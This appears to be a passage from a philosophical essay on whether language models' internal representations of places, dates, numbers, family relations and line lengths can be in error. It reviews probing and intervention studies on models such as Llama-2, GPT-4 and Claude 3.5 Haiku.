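Chen and colleagues counted an answer as right if it named the country the city is actually in. Williams objects that this was the wrong standard for these models, because their developers trained them only to predict text.

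Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name capitals, but still right if its task is to predict the next token.

Williams determines a model's task from its training, as Shea does for animals and simpler systems. During pretraining, the model learns only to predict text, so a false sentence shapes it in the same way as a true one. Many developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters reward answers for being true, truth helps to explain why the model answers as it does. An answer about Warsaw that is a success for a pretrained model can therefore be a failure for a chatbot trained this way.

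However, a model's overall task doesn't determine the target of every state inside it. Williams imagines a pretrained model continuing a story whose narrator is bad at geography. The model might start from an accurate internal record of the world's capitals and then adjust its answer to fit the narrator. That record's target would be the world, even though the model's task is only to predict text. The model might instead rely directly on how often certain names appear together.

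To tell these apart, researchers could apply Williams's test by separately changing how well the internal structure matches the world and how well it matches word statistics. This works only where the world and word statistics differ, as they probably do for Australia, where writers are likely to mention Sydney more often than the capital, Canberra. Sydney is also much closer to Jakarta (about 5,500 km) than to London (17,000 km), but English texts may well mention it more often with London. Researchers could move Sydney's activation vector closer to Jakarta's in one run and closer to London's, by the same amount, in another. If only the first change made a pretrained model better at predicting text about Sydney, the model would be relying on real distances. For a chatbot trained on ratings, researchers would measure the truth of its answers instead. Chen and colleagues changed only the match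 with the world, so they could not make this comparison.

Other work shows how closely the two candidates can agree. Godey and colleagues mention that Louwerse and Benesh (2012) predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from how often their names occur together in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain why such maps appear. They prove that if how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between the things they name, simple word-embedding models will arrange the words in a matching geometric pattern. Their predictions also fit large language models.

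So we should expect a decodable map even from a model that tracks only word statistics. But Karkada and colleagues also found that the geometry remains when they remove some of those statistics, such as those from every sentence that mentions two months together. They prove that this robustness arises when a hidden variable controls all the co-occurrences. For place names, the natural hidden variable is location. A model that recovered location would have a representation that fits both the world and the text, but we would still have to ask which fit explains the model's success.

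In 2026, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argued that the target of a language model's representations is never the world itself. It starts from teleosemantics, a family of theories, including Millikan's, on which a state represents what it was selected to track. The paper argues that pretraining selects states for tracking which words occur together, so they represent those patterns. Further training then redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of the model's answers. The paper adds that a model can still understand things about the world without representing it.

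Variations on the Polish example can separate all three proposed targets. In each case below, the model's internal state represents the capital as Warsaw.

| Situation | Target is the world | Target is human belief | Target is word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital has moved, but few people know | Error | Accurate | Accurate |
| Everyone knows it has moved, but old texts still dominate | Error | Error | Accurate |
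| It has not moved, but a new rumour has convinced everyone that it has | Accurate | Error | Accurate |

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a language model's internal states can represent the world. For a state to represent something, they require that it carry information about that thing and that training selected it for carrying that information. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world write it. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's knowledge of quarks and ancient cities. When developers train a chatbot to be accurate, training selects the states that help it give true answers. More tentatively, they think text prediction alone may be enough in some cases, such as board games. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, replies that the model's connection to the world is only borrowed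 from its human raters.

The disagreement is about whether the model represents the raters' beliefs or the real locations that their judgements are meant to track. Suppose an engineer adjusts a new thermometer until it agrees with an old one that reads one degree too high. We would normally say that the new thermometer measures temperature inaccurately, not that it accurately measures the old one's readings, because its job is to measure temperature and the engineer would replace the old thermometer on discovering the fault. Similarly, if developers check raters' judgements against an atlas and discard the mistaken ones, the cities' real locations affect which internal states survive training, even where the raters believed otherwise. If nobody checks, the case that the model represents the raters' beliefs is much stronger. For a model with pretraining only, such as the Llama-2 models that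 Gurnee and Tegmark probed, a misplaced city may not be an error until someone shows that the model relies on real locations to predict text.

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* draws on the philosophy of science and argues that the norms for using a model determine its target, so someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon misuses an accurate map. By this standard, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have defined. This claim concerns the whole model and leaves open what the activation vector for a particular city represents.

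### San Diego and Reno

Reno, Nevada, is northwest of San Diego, California, but most people think it is northeast. Stevens and Coupe found this error in 1978 by asking people in San Diego to draw the direction to Reno on a circle. They argued that people remember where the states are and use this to work out the direction between cities. Since most of Nevada lies east of most of California, people put Reno east of San Diego.

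Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 for the direction between 14 pairs of cities, ten times each. For seven pairs, judging by the larger regions that contain the cities would give the wrong direction. GPT-4 was right on 33% of these and 86% of the others. GPT-3.5 scored 16% and 86%, and Llama-2 scored 7% and 89%.

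The next table shows the seven misleading pairs. The fourth column gives the direction between the centers of the two regions, where a region is the state for American cities and the country for others. The fifth gives the initial direction of the shortest flight route.

| From and to | Expected answer | Usual wrong answer | Between regions | Shortest route | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington to Philadelphia | Northeast | Northwest | Northwest | Northeast | 10 of 10 |
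| San Diego to Reno | Northwest | Northeast | Northeast | Northwest | 2 of 10 |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | Northeast | Northwest | Northwest | Northeast | 10 of 10 |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | Southeast | Northeast | Northeast | Southeast | 1 of 10 |
| Portland to Toronto | Southeast | Northeast | Northeast | Northeast | 0 of 10 |
| Monaco to Chicago | Southwest | Northwest | Southwest | Northwest | 0 of 10 |
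| Rome to Philadelphia | Southwest | Northwest | Southwest | Northwest | 0 of 10 |

GPT-4 scored 33% because it got two questions right every time and nearly always missed the other five, so a different choice of cities could have changed its score a great deal. The expected answers to the last three questions also assume a flat map. The shortest route from Portland to Toronto starts slightly north of east, even though Toronto is further south. The models were probably not computing flight paths, but "northeast" is a defensible answer to the question. Without these three questions, GPT-4's score is 58%.

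The answer about Reno is wrong on either reading. GPT-4 made this error eight times out of ten, and the older GPT-3.5 made it only twice. San Diego and Reno are psychologists' standard example of this mistake, so a model might also have learned the correct answer from descriptions of the experiment.

#### A distorted map

GPT-4 might represent Reno as further east than it is. A model that recorded only a city's state or country would also give the usual wrong answer to the first five questions, because it would treat every city as being in the middle of its region. Gurnee and Tegmark had the same worry about their probes. But such a model would have no basis for giving directions between two cities in the same state, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 always gave the right directions from Dallas to San Antonio and from San Antonio to Houston. They must have had some information about where cities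 are within a state, though they could have learned it as separate facts.

Researchers could look for the distortion in a model whose activations they can access, but a single pair of cities would not be enough. If the longitudes of American places have a standard deviation of about 13°, an R² of 0.864 leaves a typical error of

13° × √(1 − 0.864) ≈ 4.8°.

San Diego and Reno are less than 3° apart in longitude, so a probe with this accuracy could easily reverse their order even when the model represents it correctly. Researchers would need to test many such pairs and check whether the decoded cities shift systematically towards the middles of their states.

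#### Faulty use

Fulman and colleagues asked the models for coordinates and got accurate answers. GPT-4 gave the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto, which put Toronto almost two degrees further south than Portland, but still gave the wrong direction between them. The model seems to have had a correct map and failed to use it. Fulman and colleagues conclude that the models rely on associations from text and don't calculate directions from coordinates.

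However, the coordinates a model prints are not necessarily the ones in its internal map. It could have memorised the digits for Toronto from an encyclopaedia without connecting them to a location. If no part of the model uses those digits to work out directions, they are more like the unused board information in some chess networks than a map that the model misreads. The prompt's instruction, "Just the direction, nothing else", also left the model no room to write down the coordinates and compare them.

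Newer models provide some evidence that spatial information can be present but have little effect on the answer. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families on puzzles about abstract objects, such as A being left of B and B above C. Probes recovered the relative positions best in the middle layers and much less well near the output. Even in the middle layers, R² reached only about 0.4, so the models represented the layout poorly to begin with.

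Other results can look like faulty use because of how researchers measured them. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe could decode the coordinates of places from trained Llama-3.2 models but did badly at decoding the distance between two places, with an R² of 0.20. But distance is not a linear function of coordinates, because it grows whether the second place is further east or further west of the first. A linear probe would therefore do badly even with perfect coordinates. Direction is a fairer test, because whether one city is east of another depends only on the difference between their longitudes.

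Stevens and Coupe's explanation suggests a different kind of faulty use. A model might accurately store that Reno is in Nevada, that San Diego is in California, and that Nevada is east of California, then wrongly infer that Reno is east of San Diego. The model would then have accurate representations of the states but no representation of how the two cities are related, and no city would be in the wrong place on any internal map.

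#### Human error copied from text

Fulman and colleagues think the error comes at least partly from the training text, where people repeat misconceptions or simplify the geography. This would explain where the error came from, so it doesn't compete directly with the other two explanations. Mistaken sentences about Reno could distort the model's map, or they could teach the model to answer "northeast" without affecting its map.

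The origin of the error does matter for identifying the target. If training gave the model the function of matching what people believe, then "northeast" is an accurate report of a common belief, and only the people who hold it are mistaken. If the model's function is to give true answers, it has reproduced their mistake.

Copying can't explain every failure of this kind, because models also have trouble with places that nobody has written about. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) described simulated houses to 13 models and asked where things were. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of the questions about basic facts, but only about 23% of those that required a change of viewpoint or a direction across the whole scene. Telling it to write out its reasoning first raised its score on the harder questions by 32 percentage points,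 but the same instruction made a smaller model worse. Native speakers given only the text got none of the harder questions right, so these questions are difficult for people too.

The same method could be applied to the Reno error with invented geography. Researchers could describe two imaginary states, one mostly east of the other, and give coordinates for one city in each, placing the eastern state's city further west. No text contains a human mistake about these cities for a model to copy. If a model still put the eastern state's city further east, it would be making Stevens and Coupe's inference itself. If it made the mistake only about real cities, copying would be the better explanation.

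Training can also change the map. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trained GPT, Qwen and Gemma models to link descriptions with locations, and probes then decoded coordinates more accurately than they did from the original models. One of the most successful methods supplied locations as continuous vectors and never showed the model coordinates as text, so memorised digits cannot account for the improvement. Asking such a model about Reno before and after this training would help to test whether a distorted map causes the wrong directions. If the decoded positions improved but the wrong directions persisted, the map would be an unlikely cause.

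## Unequal spacing of dates in language models

A timeline can have every event in the right order and still get the intervals between them wrong. Several recent studies suggest that language models space years and numbers unevenly in this way. Whether that is an error depends on what the spacing is for.

### Dates decoded from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to decode dates as well as places from Llama-2's activations. The table gives their results for the 70-billion-parameter model. They did not report errors in years, so those in the last column are estimated from R² and the spread of the dates.

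| Dates | Number | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error, whole period left out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of historical figures, 1000 BC–AD 2000 | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 | At least 125 years |
| Songs, films and books, 1950–2020 | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 | About 7 years |
| *New York Times* headlines, 2010–2020 | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 | About 1.6 years |

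The estimates for artworks and headlines assume that dates are spread evenly over the period. The first dataset has 37,539 people and at most 350 deaths per decade, so it must cover at least 107 decades, which sets a lower limit on the error.

The probe's errors in years are largest for historical figures. As a share of the period covered, the errors are largest for headlines, many of which give little clue to their date. The probe did better when the researchers added a full stop to each headline and read the activations there, so some of the original error came from reading the wrong token.

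Leaving a whole century, decade or year out of the training data hardly affected the probes, whereas leaving out a country had more than doubled the error on the world map. Leaving out a type of artwork, for example by training a probe on songs and films and testing it on books, raised the error from 0.159 to 0.271. The probes still ordered the dates well, which suggests that they shifted all works of the missing type earlier or later.

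Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the main directions of variation in the activations. As they added more directions, the order of the decoded dates improved much faster than their accuracy. They take this as a sign that the model has its own scale for time, which the probe must convert into calendar years.

### More room for recent years

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured such a scale in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the activations for the years 1900 to 1999, which lie along a bending curve. The order along the curve is almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years are further apart than earlier ones. When they replaced each year with

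log(2019 − year),

distances along the curve matched the differences with a correlation of 0.99. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. By this formula, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues chose the formula after even spacing had failed, so it needs testing on other models.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, studied what models write. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the ratings with three measures of distance: the difference between the logarithms of the years, the number of digits that have to change, and a distance centred on the reference year R = 2025. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the last of these is

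d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |.

For years on opposite sides of the reference year, the two logarithms are added. This measure fitted best for six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o (R² = 0.54) and Llama-3.1-70B (0.58). The two smallest Llama models gave ratings unrelated to any of the measures. Li, Yao and colleagues could also estimate the reference year in five models by finding where each model rated neighbouring years least alike. The estimates ranged from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

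These similarity ratings are weaker evidence for a compressed timeline than they seem. The researchers did not test the plain difference in years. The logarithm of the year is almost the same measure over this range, since it makes the first century only 1.6 times as long as the last. When they asked about numbers instead of years, the measure centred on 2025 was again the best fit for GPT-4o, so its fit to that model's ratings of years may have little to do with time. A model that rates 1610 and 1640 as more similar than 1990 and 2020 also doesn't necessarily represent the earlier interval as shorter, since the rating may correctly reflect that life changed less in those years.

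### Numbers and lengths of time

The evidence for compression is stronger for numbers than for dates. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* that models' similarity ratings for numbers reflect both logarithmic distance and differences in the digits. Logarithmic distance fitted the ratings better than plain numerical distance.

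*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared activations for numbers from 1 to 1,000, durations from a second to a year, and lengths from a metre to 1,000 km. In the best-fitting layers of Llama-3-8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83–88% of the variation in distances between their vectors, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14–32%. An even scale was not the best fit for any of the three quantities at any layer tested in Llama or Mistral.

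Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, gave seven models scenarios with time horizons from one day to 500 years. Position along a direction from "short" to "long" rose roughly with the logarithm of the horizon, with an average R² between 0.91 and 0.95. However, the study used only ten horizons, and the longest was more than 180,000 times the shortest. If their logarithms were roughly evenly spaced, a model that encoded only their order would give a similar result.

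Cacioli suggests that compression comes from the training text. In a sample of 500,000 web documents, small numbers were much more common than large ones, and a logarithmic scale gives the common numbers more room. Text about dates may have a similar effect. Li, Yao and colleagues found that their measure centred on 2025 was also the best fit for two of three text-embedding models.

### Five events on two scales

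The next table places five events on an even scale and on the scale that Modell and colleagues found in GPT-2. Both scales run from 0 to 77, the number of years between the first event and the last.

| Event | Year | Even scale | Compressed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the *Titanic* | 1912 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall Street crash | 1929 | 17 | 10.5 |
| End of the Second World War | 1945 | 33 | 22.3 |
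| First Moon landing | 1969 | 57 | 46.1 |
| Fall of the Berlin Wall | 1989 | 77 | 77 |

The events are in the same order on both scales but are spaced differently. The Moon landing came 24 years after the war and 20 years before the fall of the Wall. On the compressed scale these intervals are 23.7 and 30.9, so the shorter interval is represented as the longer one.

Suppose someone knows the unit of each scale but not where 2019 lies on it. They read the compressed scale as if it were evenly spaced for the first three questions below, but know that it is logarithmic for the last.

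| Question | Even scale | Compressed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two events came first? | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Which of two events is nearer in time to a third? | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| How many years apart are two events? | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| In 2019, how many times as long ago was one event as another? | No answer | 10 of 10 |

A reader can answer the last question from the compressed scale because equal distances on it represent equal ratios of time remaining until 2019. Moving 42 units toward 2019 halves the time remaining. The even scale shows the number of years between two events, but it doesn't show the ratio unless 2019 is marked on it.

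### Is compression an error?

The compressed timeline is accurate if its target is the order of events, but inaccurate almost everywhere if its target is elapsed time and equal distances are supposed to stand for equal intervals. As with the mirror-image map, we have to know which relations the structure represents before we can call it wrong.

In *More about Error*, Cummins gives the Fahrenheit scale as an example of a scheme that cannot represent everything about its subject, because it cannot represent ratios of temperature. Measured from absolute zero, a day at 80 °F is only 8% hotter than a day at 40 °F, not twice as hot. This does not make a thermometer reading of 80 °F wrong. An error occurs only if a system uses the readings to represent ratios, and that error is forced, since no pair of readings would get the ratios right in general.

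The limitation also depends on how the system reads the scale. Anyone who adds 459.67 to a Fahrenheit temperature can calculate ratios correctly. Similarly, later layers of a network could convert a compressed timeline into years, since no two dates share a position on it. The marks for 1, 2 and 3 on a slide rule are unevenly spaced so that people can multiply by adding lengths. They are correctly placed because the user is supposed to read them logarithmically. On Millikan's view, a compressed timeline would likewise be accurate about elapsed time if training had fitted the later layers to convert its positions into years.

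Because the scale is compressed, a slip of one unit is an error of 1.8 years around 1912 but only half a year around 1989. A model that mostly predicts text about recent events might do better with this arrangement than with equal precision throughout. The timeline would then be effective in Cummins's sense, although the individual slips would still be inaccurate.

Whether later layers correct the scale therefore has to be tested, and the existing interventions don't settle it. Gurnee and Tegmark set the activation of one time-sensitive neuron in the smallest Llama-2 to different values, which changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. This shows that the neuron affects the dates the model gives, but it doesn't show how the model reads distances between dates.

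Cacioli intervened on Llama's representations of numbers. At an early layer, changes along the direction for magnitude affected the model's comparisons about four times as much as changes in random directions. At a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, they had only 1.2 times the effect of random changes. If nothing uses the later pattern, then on an exploitation account it represents nothing and so cannot misrepresent. But Cacioli changed only one direction at a time, so the model might use the pattern in a way this test misses.

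The models' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Llama and Mistral did no better than chance at comparing durations, although their activations for durations were arranged logarithmically. The questions mixed units, and "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" had quite different activations, so the models may have failed at converting units. Correct answers about calendar years do not show that a model uses a timeline, because it can find the interval between 1912 and 1929 by subtracting the digits.

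A better test would move a date's representation along the curve and measure how far the model's answer shifts. If later layers decode the scale logarithmically, a step of 10 units towards the present should shift the answer by about 16 years for an event from 1912 and about 8 years for one from 1969. If they treat the scale as evenly spaced, both answers should shift by the same number of years, and the model would be misrepresenting elapsed time.

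### Straight probes and bent timelines

Some of the apparent evenness or unevenness in the spacing could come from the researchers' methods. Training a linear probe on true dates selects the combination of activations that best fits an evenly spaced calendar, so the probe tends to hide compression of the dates.

*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured spacing of numbers can depend on the method. Using numbers near successive powers of ten, it estimates a factor β by which the gap between one power and the next grows. β would be 10 on an even scale and 1 on a logarithmic one. Along the main direction of variation in the activations, found without using the numbers' values, β was between 0.54 and 1.33 in six models. With a linear probe trained on those values, it was between 1.15 and 14.87. A high R² from a probe like Gurnee and Tegmark's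 is therefore compatible with a compressed timeline.

A straight-line probe can also introduce errors. Suppose a model stores the five events only as positions on the compressed scale. The best straight line from those positions to calendar years has an R² of 0.97, but it places the *Titanic* in 1918, the end of the war in 1940, the Moon landing in 1963 and the fall of the Wall in 1994. The dates are too late at both ends and too early in the middle. If later layers read the scale logarithmically, these errors come from fitting a straight line, and the model represents every date correctly.

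Measuring straight-line distances between activations causes a different problem. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two years occur together in text depends mainly on the interval between them, and falls off roughly exponentially. In their simplest model, the squared distance between the vectors for two years t years apart is

2(1 − e^(−t/σ)),

where σ sets how quickly the association fades. If σ is 50 years, two dates 200 years apart are only 2.3 times as far from each other as two dates 10 years apart. Long intervals look compressed, but the timeline itself is even, because every 10-year interval has the same length wherever it falls. The years lie on a curve that bends back towards itself, and the straight line takes a short cut.

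Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that such short cuts affect a model's answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple sums about people's ages and compared distances between its activations with distances between its output probabilities, measured along a curve. Distances along the curve of activations had a correlation of 0.999 with the output distances, while straight-line distances had a correlation of 0.36. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the answers passed through neighbouring values in order. When they moved them along a straight line, the answers jumped. The 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks, because distances summed along two ordered chains correlate strongly unless the steps are very uneven.

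Researchers can distinguish bending from compression by comparing equal intervals at different dates. Bending alone shortens long intervals by the same amount everywhere, while compression makes the 1910s shorter than the 1980s. GPT-2's timeline is compressed by this test, since Modell and colleagues still found recent decades longer when they measured along the curve. If the compression depends on how far a date is from the model's own present, the stretched part should shift to later dates in models trained on later text.

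## Errors produced by altering a model's internal structure

Most of the evidence about timelines concerns their shape. Researchers have stronger evidence that a wrong structure causes mistakes when they damage the structure and correctly predict the mistakes that follow. They did this by editing discs in Othello-GPT and moving cities in GPT-Neo. Researchers made more detailed predictions in two later studies, one on families described in a prompt and the other on the number of characters in a line of text. What the model should represent is less open to dispute in these studies than it was for cities, because the text determines every fact the model has to represent.

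### Putting Eve in Beth's place

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the text did not state. The 14 settings included families, company hierarchies, comparisons of age or height, and networks of genes. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

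To find out how the models store a family, Qin and colleagues combined activations from two descriptions in what they call a mosaic experiment:

1. They run the model on the description of Alice, Beth and Carol and record its activation vectors for every token at every layer.
2. They do the same with "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona."
3. In the first recording, they replace the vectors for the first "Beth" with those for the first "Eve".
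4. They ask the model a question while holding its activations for the description at these mixed values.

Eve's vectors come from a text in which her mother is Daisy. If they contained that fact, the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother. If they contained only Eve's name and a place in a family, Eve should take Beth's place. The table gives Gemma-3-27B's answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
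| Who is Eve's mother? | Alice |
| Who is Eve's daughter? | Carol |
| Who is Carol's grandmother? | Alice |
| Who is Alice's daughter? | Probability divided between Beth and Eve |

The most informative result is that Carol appears as Eve's daughter. The researchers replaced only the first of the two mentions of Beth. As a string of words, the altered text would be "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which doesn't mention Eve having a daughter. The model must have recorded that the daughter in the first sentence and the mother in the second are the same person.

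Qin and colleagues ran each experiment 50 times with new names and plotted the probabilities of the answers instead of giving success rates. They found similar patterns in every setting and every model, provided the model could do the original task.

These are clear cases of misrepresentation. The target is the family in the first description, but the content now includes Eve, and this mismatch explains the wrong answers. Unlike Othello-GPT, the models could not undo the edit in later layers, because the researchers fixed the activations for the description at every layer.

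### Names and roles

Qin and colleagues also found that a person's vector is roughly the sum of one vector for the name and another for the role:

v(name, role) ≈ n(name) + r(role).

Suppose that, in two dimensions, the name Daisy is (3, 1), the role of grandmother is (0, 4) and the role of granddaughter is (2, 0). Adding the name to each role gives (3, 5) for Daisy the grandmother and (5, 1) for Daisy the granddaughter. Subtracting the first sum from the second cancels the name and leaves (2, −4), the change from grandmother to granddaughter. If the name Alice is (1, 2), Alice the grandmother is (1, 6). Adding (2, −4) gives (3, 2), which is Alice the granddaughter.

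The researchers measured this change on one set of names, then added it to the vector for Alice and subtracted it from the vector for Carol. The models then mostly answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged places. The edit didn't always work for comparisons such as which place is further east. Qin and colleagues suspect that tokens after the names carry copies of the original roles, which the edit left unchanged.

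### Links or a single map?

A model could store a family as links between pairs of people and join the links when a question requires it. It could also work out each person's position while reading and keep all the positions on one map, much as an animal can track its location by adding up its movements.

To test this, Qin and colleagues used a second description, "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", in which Alice and Carol are sisters. They copied the activations for "has daughter Carol" from this description into the original one. If those activations contain only the link from Beth to Carol, Alice should still be Carol's grandmother. If they contain Carol's position relative to Alice, the two should become sisters.

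The answers were mostly consistent with links, but when the researchers copied activations in the opposite direction, from the original description into the one about sisters, some of Gemma-3-27B's answers followed the original description and others the one about sisters. Since the altered activations were identical for every question, the model may keep both kinds of record. Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which one it uses.

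A model that stores positions would make different mistakes from one that stores links. In a line of five generations, Alice, Beth, Carol, Dana and Ella form ten pairs. If a model stored positions and only Carol's was wrong, it would get the four pairs that include her wrong. If it stored links and only the one between Beth and Carol was wrong, it would get six pairs wrong, because Alice and Beth would both have the wrong relation to Carol, Dana and Ella. It would still get Carol's relation to Dana right.

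### False memories that work in one direction

Links, unlike positions on a map, can contradict each other. Qin and colleagues produced such a contradiction by changing what the model retrieves from the description. In a transformer, each token has keys, which determine when later tokens retrieve information from it, and values, which are the information they retrieve. Some key-value pairs lead from a name to a role, and others lead from a role to a name. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model goes from the name Beth to her role, then to her mother's role, and then to her mother's name.

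To find the pairs that matter, the researchers replaced keys and values with their averages over many sets of names. In Gemma-3-27B, keeping about 200 keys and values, or 1% of the total, was enough for the model to answer questions about the family. In the other ten models, they kept between 0.9% and 14%.

They then changed "Alice" to "Daisy" only in the pairs that lead from a role to a name. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter, but now identified Daisy as Beth's mother. A printed map can have the same fault if its index correctly lists Alder under square B4 but the map labels it "Dunmore" in that square. A reader who looks up Alder will find the right place, but one who starts from the square will get the wrong name.

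This is an awkward case for the idea that a representation's content is the state of affairs it would fit exactly, because no family with one mother per child fits both answers. The links between the roles and the route from Alice's name to her role are correct, so we can still locate the misrepresentation in the route back to a name.

Similar edits failed in some settings, including comparisons of speed, probably because the model stores the same information more than once. At some stages of the search, the model could answer from either the keys and values that the researchers had kept or the ones they had discarded. The small set they kept is therefore sufficient for the answers but not necessary.

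### How a model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. The model receives tokens of varying length and no information about how the page looks, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains. In the main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit because it needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. The model correctly gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

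The model represents the character count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions of its activations, and the line width as a position on another curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width.

A circle gives a simplified picture of why the curve is useful. Put the count c at angle cα and the width w at angle wα, and rotate the count by a further εα. The dot product of the two vectors is then

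cos((w − c − ε)α),

which is largest when the line is ε characters short of its full width. If the count and the width were points on a straight line through zero, their product would be proportional to cw. It would keep growing as the line filled up, with no peak near the end.

The model uses several of these heads with different offsets because a single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. The heads respond to the relative positions of points on the two curves, which is unusually clear evidence of exploitation.

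To test the role of the character count, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the model's average activations for a count of 42 and added those for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The next word would fit if the count were 40 or lower, so a low enough false count leads the model to write past the edge. Erasing these dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, so the edits did not just damage the model generally.

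Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated the line-breaking tests on open models and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it performs.

### A marker that disturbs the count

Gurnee and colleagues also caused mistakes without editing the activations. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, the characters @@ mark positions, and it can make sense to start counting from them. Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in diffs they attend to @@ instead.

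When the researchers inserted @@ into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it there too, and the model became much less likely to break the line. They then tried 180 other pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that strongly disrupted this prediction were mostly other symbols used in code, such as >> and }}, and pairs that drew more attention from the heads tended to do more damage.

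The model made a related mistake when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter. It could wrongly choose a line containing @@, but not if the text after the marker was longer than the other line. This is what we would expect if the model counted from the marker.

Misrepresentation is the better diagnosis here, although one could argue that the heads accurately represent a different target, the distance from the last marker. Later layers use the heads' result as the length of the whole line, and the model succeeds in ordinary prose because that length matches the distance from the last marker. The error is unforced, because the curve has a point for the correct length.

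It is less clear whether @@ distorts the current count or the represented width. It may distort the width, because heads that attend from one line break to the previous one measure finished lines. Researchers could find out by decoding both quantities from the altered passage.

### Do ordinary errors have the same cause?

As with the edited boards in Othello-GPT, these experiments do not show whether a wrong structure also causes the model's ordinary errors. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes about families without any intervention. In 20 of them it has stored the wrong family, and in the other 80 it has stored the right one but retrieves the wrong name. Corrupting the stored family might produce the predicted mistake every time, even though storing the wrong family causes only a fifth of the ordinary mistakes.

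An intervention can also activate pathways the model never normally uses, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* left open how to recognise such cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could switch them on.

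In a task about choosing "he" or "she", checking how far the altered activations were from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting these cases. Given one success that depended on a planted pathway and one that didn't, the distance to the nearest natural activation ranked them correctly only 21–46% of the time. Liu and Chen did better by restricting the activity of later units to its natural range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared, but this method was unreliable when every unit in the hidden pathway stayed within its usual range.

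In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the same method found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in later units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% when the researchers searched for an effective direction after excluding those most likely to be genuine.

The mosaic experiments seem less exposed to this problem because Qin and colleagues took the vectors for Eve from a real prompt rather than searching for a change that would produce a chosen answer. A hidden pathway would also have to make Eve both Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. The combination of activations is still unnatural, so Liu and Chen's test would be worth applying. The @@ illusion avoids the problem almost entirely because the model computes all of its own activations, although the marker rarely appears in ordinary prose.

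In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) examined mistakes that were not deliberately induced. Each prompt contained eight nouns paired with eight action words, then 64 random tokens, then a question about which action word went with one of the nouns. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe still decoded the correct word 32% of the time on average across 14 models, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. In a similar task, pushing the activations towards the decoded word raised the accuracy of eight models by an average of 17 percentage points.

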